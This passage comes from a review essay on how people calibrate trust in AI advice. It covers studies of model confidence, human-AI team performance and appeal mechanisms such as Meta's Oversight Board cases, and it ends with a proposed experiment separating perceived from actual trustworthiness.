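A language model often produces information about its uncertainty that users never see. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and the probability of the chosen option can serve as a measure of its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues compared this probability with how sure people were that the model's answer was right after reading it. In an invented example from their paper, the model gives its answer a probability of 46 per cent, while the reader is 95 per cent sure that it is right.

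Across two experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so they had to judge largely by how the explanation sounded. When they read the models' usual explanations, people tended to overestimate how often the answers were right, and their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did.

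The researchers then had the models write explanations in nine versions, combining three lengths with wording of low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An officer needs information like this, which varies from case to case, to decide which advice to reject.

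The method works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, which was often not the case for the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested. The models in the study also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may express doubt differently. The main results concern what people believed rather than what they did. An officer who thinks an answer is 60 per cent likely to be right may still follow it, and may be right to do so if her own guess is less likely to be correct.

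General warnings seem to have less effect. Ventura and colleagues told one of their five groups that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo of a skin lesion could change the AI's prediction a great deal. Of the five introductions, only this warning reliably affected how well people's ratings of single predictions matched the system's performance, and that effect depended on which measure of performance the researchers used. The warning had no reliable effect on people's overall trust in the system. People's ratings also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

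The study measured the gap between people's trust in single predictions and the system's performance. The set of cases a person saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in this gap, while the introduction explained about 3 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. But much the same result could occur even if nobody noticed. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, they would be perfectly calibrated on a set that was 70 per cent correct and 20 points off on a set that was 90 per cent correct. The study also didn't measure whether people would have acted on the predictions.

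### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. The paper expresses the differences in standard deviations so that it can compare tasks scored in different ways.

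| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |

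Adding an AI usually helped people, but on average whichever of the two was better at the task would have done better still alone. The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 measurements and doesn't differ significantly from zero, though it does differ significantly from the result for decisions. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI did together.

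How good people were at the task relative to the AI mattered much more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to listen to the AI. They haven't tested this, but it would explain why Beth's performance is unusual, since she is much worse than the model on her own but beats it when she uses it.

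A bank whose model outperforms its officers should therefore expect that letting them override it will somewhat reduce accuracy. The law may still require a person to take part, and then the useful comparison is between officers with the model and officers without it, which is much more favourable to combining the two. An officer may also know things that the model doesn't, such as that the applicant has signed a contract for a better job, whereas in a task like spotting fake reviews, people see only the text that the AI sees.

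These averages are a poor guide to any particular bank, because nearly 98 per cent of the variation in the comparison with the better party reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. AI systems have also improved a lot since June 2023, which has probably moved more tasks into the group where the AI is stronger and a person's overrides make the results worse.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did best. On average, these combinations performed better than either the person or the AI alone, by 0.22, but with so few results this could be due to chance.

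### What laboratory tasks leave out

Schemmer and colleagues paid participants 12 cents for each correct answer. A loan officer's mistake can leave an applicant without a house or cost the bank thousands of dollars, and her manager may ask her to account for it. Higher stakes might make her check more carefully, but they might also make her follow the model more, because a bad loan is easier to defend if the model recommended it than if she overrode the model to approve it.

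This research also includes few experts. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, and seven of the studies only simulated the AI. Professionals can be misled too, since radiologists in the mammography experiment followed planted errors. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores in real work, where they had other information.

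Field studies can show whether a way of using AI works in practice, but they seldom record what people would have decided alone. A Swedish trial (Lång et al., 2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI rated each mammogram's risk, and most went to one radiologist while the riskiest went to two. The radiologists also saw the areas that the AI found suspicious. Radiologists in the AI group detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in ordinary screening, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. This result is encouraging for dividing the work in advance, but it doesn't show how often radiologists accepted a wrong rating, because the trial compared two whole procedures.

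Most experiments also last for a single session, and people's behaviour may change over months of use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the fall. If the AI caused it, long use could weaken the independent judgement that people need to catch the AI's errors.

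These measures fit AI agents least well. RAIR and RSR require a person's own answer to each question, but people give work to an agent to avoid doing it themselves. If the bank's agent takes 20 steps to process a loan application and each step has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, about 18 in 100 applications will contain at least one. An officer who checks ten of those 100 at random will find about two of the 18. To find more, she has to guess which applications contain errors before opening them. The bank could measure how well she does this by planting errors in some applications and counting how many of those she chooses to open.

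## Does a way to contest decisions make a system more trustworthy, or only more trusted?

When the applicant wins her appeal, she gets her loan, but the bank's system becomes more reliable only if somebody uses her case to fix the cause of the error. Supporters of contestability expect that her challenge will reveal the wrong salary of $32,000 in her file, the bank will trace it to a clerk's typing error, and a new check on typed salaries will protect later applicants who would never have complained. Each step has conditions that a bank can easily fail to meet.

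| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A challenge reveals an error | Someone affected suspects the error and appeals, and the reviewer sees evidence that the first decision lacked |
| The bank finds the cause | Staff record why each appeal succeeded and look for patterns across cases |
| The bank repairs the cause | Whoever finds the fault can get the data, the model or the rule changed |
| The repair helps people who never complained | The same fault affects them, and the repair covers their files too |

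Even the first step can fail because of how the appeal is designed. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for people who moderate online platforms, explains that some appeal reviews copy the original review as closely as possible, with little or no extra information. Otherwise, moderators and reviewers may apply different standards and keep removing and restoring the same post. But such a review can't catch errors in the original information, such as a wrong salary in the file.

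### A contested post that changed Instagram's software

All four steps have worked in at least one documented case. In 2020, Instagram's software removed a post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples. The case went to the Oversight Board, an outside body that Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta), had set up to review some of its decisions. Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020, later updated) says the company had already restored the post because the post broke no rule. After the Board ruled in January 2021, the company also began leaving up identical posts in similar contexts.

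The Board also urged Meta to improve its detection of text in images so that its software would recognise posts of this kind. Meta deployed an improvement in July 2021, according to its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. In one 30-day period in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that Meta says the old system would have removed. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Educational posts about ovulation* (2024) describes a further upgrade, with new software for recognising health content in images, that helped send another 3,500 posts to human review over 30 days in 2023.

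The repair took about six months from the ruling, compared with more than two and a half years for Robodebt. Most of the people it helped had presumably never appealed to the Board. But these are Meta's own figures, and they count posts that reached a reviewer rather than posts that stayed up. The repair was also incomplete: in May 2025, the Oversight Board decided cases about 15 more breast cancer posts, and Meta conceded that every removal had been wrong.

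The change also depended on Meta's willingness to make it, because the Board's recommendations, unlike its rulings on individual posts, do not bind the company. The Board had separately encouraged Meta to set up a continuous internal audit, as Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) notes. An audit can find the same faults without waiting for someone to complain, so contesting decisions is not always the best way to learn about errors.

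Contesting a decision can also improve the appeals process. Meta removed a meme that mocked denial of the Armenian genocide, and the Oversight Board overturned the removal in 2021. The Board recommended letting users say in an appeal that their post was satire or condemned the hateful content it showed. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* reports that the company began letting users add such context in 2023, and that users submitted more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024. Reviewers can now learn something that the first decision missed, though the number of appeals doesn't show how often this changes the result.

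### Being heard can make a wrong decision acceptable

Now suppose the bank adds a line to its refusal letters, "You may ask for a review", and hires a reviewer who confirms every refusal. Applicants who never appeal see only the line. They may think better of the bank, although it makes as many mistakes as before.

Research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge the fairness of a process apart from its result, gives some reason to expect this. In work dating back to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker in the 1970s, people who had a strong influence over the process were more likely to consider a decision against them fair. Yurrita and colleagues cite a related model by Tom Tyler, in which such judgements also affect whether people comply and cooperate with an authority. Judging a decision by its process is reasonable up to a point. An applicant refused by a bank usually can't tell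 whether the refusal was right, but she can tell whether anybody listened, and a bank that listens may well be more careful.

People also respond to being heard even when it can't change the outcome. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley set students a work goal. Some students could give their opinion before the researchers fixed the goal, some only afterwards, when they could no longer change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke afterwards rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did, but less fair than those who spoke beforehand did. A bank could therefore benefit from listening to applicants even if it ignored what they said. Applicants who feel they had a fair hearing may also be less likely to challenge a wrong refusal further.

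### An experiment with a refused loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested how explanations, human oversight and contestability affect what people think of a loan decision. Each of 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused. The researchers varied four things independently, which made 24 versions of the story:

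- The bank either explained the refusal, with the weight of each factor and some counterfactuals, or only listed the information it had requested.
- The process was either fully automated, or an employee checked decisions about which the system had low confidence.
- Kim either could not contest the refusal, could object and send new information to the same decision-maker, or could ask a different person to decide again from the information already provided.
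- The loan was for either a house or a holiday.

Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer. The option to contest the decision made them rate the process as fairer, and accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the process seemed, and the data favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about seven to one. The purpose of the loan didn't change these results. Ratings of the process predicted people's overall sense of fairness better than ratings of the information did.

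Contestability raised the process rating, which averages seven questions, but by far the largest change was on the question about whether decisions can be corrected. People who have just read that Kim can appeal will naturally agree that decisions can be corrected. The averages for whether Kim had a voice or any influence also rose, but stayed negative on a scale from −3 to 3.

| | No way to contest | New information, same decision-maker | Same information, new person |
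|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Participants rated the overall process about equally fair under both routes, but the routes are very different for the applicant with the wrong salary. She can send her payslip under one, while under the other a new reviewer may read $32,000 again. Kim's story contained no such error, so participants had little reason to notice the difference. Still, the promise of an appeal was enough to improve the ratings, even though nobody in the experiment used one or saw one succeed. That supports the worry about the line in the bank's letter, although the researchers measured perceived fairness, not trust.

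### Why appeals did not help in content moderation

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment, reported in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, that compared several forms of appeal against social media moderation decisions with having no appeal. None of the forms made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

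Differences in the questions may explain part of the disagreement. If an appeal mainly convinces people that errors can be corrected, a rating that includes error correction will rise more than a general rating of trustworthiness. The comparison groups may matter too. In the loan experiment, people without an appeal read that Kim couldn't contest the decision "due to time constraints", and some of the difference may reflect annoyance at that excuse.

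The experience of appealing may matter more. Participants in the moderation experiment wrote appeals, while Kim's readers only learned that an appeal was possible. Writing to a platform that has already decided against you could easily remove any confidence the offer created. Carolina Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* describes barriers and loopholes people encountered when using Instagram's and TikTok's automated appeals to recover posts and accounts.

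Loan and moderation decisions also provoke different objections. Most of Kim's readers accepted that income and credit history were reasonable grounds for a loan decision. People in the moderation experiment objected to the decision itself, but also to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal about one post can't settle the broader complaints. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports that users in later workshops wanted representation, better communication and more compassion, which require much more than a better appeal form. No experiment has yet tested these explanations against one another, so the disagreement is unresolved.

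### Learning mainly from people who can complain

A bank that does want to learn from appeals might add the successful ones to its model's training data, but the appeals it receives come from an unusual group of applicants. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) interviewed people seeking land and housing benefits near Chennai in India and affordable housing around Boston, along with officials and the charity workers, case managers and lawyers who help applicants. Applicants needed clear information about a decision to contest it, but information alone was not enough. The continuing work of these helpers, which the researchers call "accompaniment", a term from community health care, often made contesting possible.

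These services didn't use algorithms, so the claim that the same barriers would distort a model is an inference. But Karusala and colleagues also cite research on AI decisions in areas such as lending, in which vulnerable people felt more indebted to the system than sceptical of it or unjustly treated. Those borrowers would be unlikely to appeal.

Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 salaried and 1,000 self-employed applicants, and 100 refusals in each group are wrong. A payslip settles most salaried cases, while a self-employed person may need years of accounts and someone to help present them. So 40 salaried applicants win appeals, but only 5 self-employed applicants do. If the bank retrains its model on these results and treats every other refusal as correct, the error rate in its training data will be 4 per cent for salaried refusals and 0.5 per cent for self-employed refusals, when the true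 rate for both is 10 per cent. The retrained model will become more lenient mainly towards salaried applicants. If the bank has a fixed amount to lend, self-employed applicants may end up with fewer loans than before the retraining.

The bank could correct for this by counting each self-employed win 20 times and each salaried win 2.5 times, which brings both groups to 100, although weighting can't help a group with no wins. The bank would also have to re-examine a random sample of uncontested refusals to find those weights, and it could then train on that sample directly.

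Repairing the cause is safer than retraining on the appealed cases. A check on typed salaries protects everyone whose salary a clerk might mistype, including people whose group has never appealed. But the bank would still tend to first find the faults that affect people who are confident enough to complain. Karusala and colleagues suggest that organisations take on more of the burden of preventing refusals and helping people contest them.

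### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

The danger discussed so far is that an appeal raises trust above what the system deserves. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to making a match between trust and trustworthiness the general goal. They use "bidirectional alignment" to mean, roughly, that people and AI tools work out together what the problem is and what remains uncertain.

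Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker at a fork in foggy weather. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's advice about distance was justified, but she might have done better to wait or turn back. Benk and Sokol distinguish between choosing an option, choosing how to decide, and working out which goals and options matter. Following an AI's advice is one way to decide, and others include applying a rule or asking someone else. Calibrated trust helps only with whether to use the AI's advice.

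They accept that calibration suits "small-world" problems, where the options and possible consequences are known. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown or unknowable, so there may be no correct answer to judge the AI against. The AI can also change what a person wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

Other researchers argue instead that studies need to define the decision problem better. Guo and colleagues, whose reliance benchmark appeared in the previous section, assume known payoffs and an ideal decision-maker. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argued in 2025 that studies without such a framework can describe what people do but can't rigorously show that they decided badly. Benk and Sokol reply that requiring one rules out the decisions of most interest. Their own approach judges the process more than the outcome, which they admit is a difficulty because few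 people would call the injured hiker's decision a success.

They present an argument but no experiment, and their paper's title is stronger than its text, where they say that trust is still relevant and object to calibration as an all-purpose aim. Calibrated trust is still a sensible target for the loan officer, because she has to accept or reject each score and the bank can check at least its approved loans against repayment. But even if every officer's trust were perfectly calibrated, the bank could be asking the wrong question. For instance, it might never consider whether a smaller loan would suit an applicant it refuses. The applicant can raise that question by contesting the refusal, if the bank accepts objections to its criteria as well as to its data.

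### A test that could separate trust from trustworthiness

Neither experiment on appeals can show whether the reassurance was deserved, because neither compared people's ratings with the errors that appeals corrected. A better experiment would vary the appeal route and the true error rate independently. Participants could play a lending game in groups of ten, with each group sharing one automated lender. Each participant represents a series of invented applicants, knows their real salaries, and earns money when a deserving one gets a loan. The lender wrongly refuses either 5 or 20 per cent of deserving applicants because of faults in its records. Contesting a refusal costs a few cents, and each group gets one of four appeal routes.

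| Appeal route | Corrects the contested refusal | Repairs the cause for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A reviewer who confirms everything | No | No |
| A reviewer who corrects valid cases | Yes | No |
| The same, and the lender fixes the fault | Yes | Yes |

All groups with an appeal would read the same description of it. Before play starts, the researchers would ask everyone how many of the next 100 deserving applicants they expect the lender to refuse. This question avoids the problems of general trust ratings. If people with an appeal expect fewer errors than people without one, the offer alone has reassured them. The researchers would ask again after the last round, and would count contests, corrections and remaining errors throughout.

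If appeals only reassure people, participants will stay about equally optimistic under all three appeal routes and both error rates. If people learn from experience, those whose appeals went to the reviewer who confirms every decision will become more pessimistic, especially where 20 per cent of decisions are wrong. The researchers would test whether the lender has become more trustworthy by measuring later errors among participants who never contested a decision. Those errors should fall only under the last route, and only if enough other participants contested theirs.

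Researchers should also measure how often people contest decisions. If people contest fewer wrong refusals when an appeal looks reassuring, offering the appeal may keep errors from being found. Researchers should run the experiment as a game and tell participants afterwards about the useless reviewer, since a bank can't ethically give real applicants an appeal it knows will fail.
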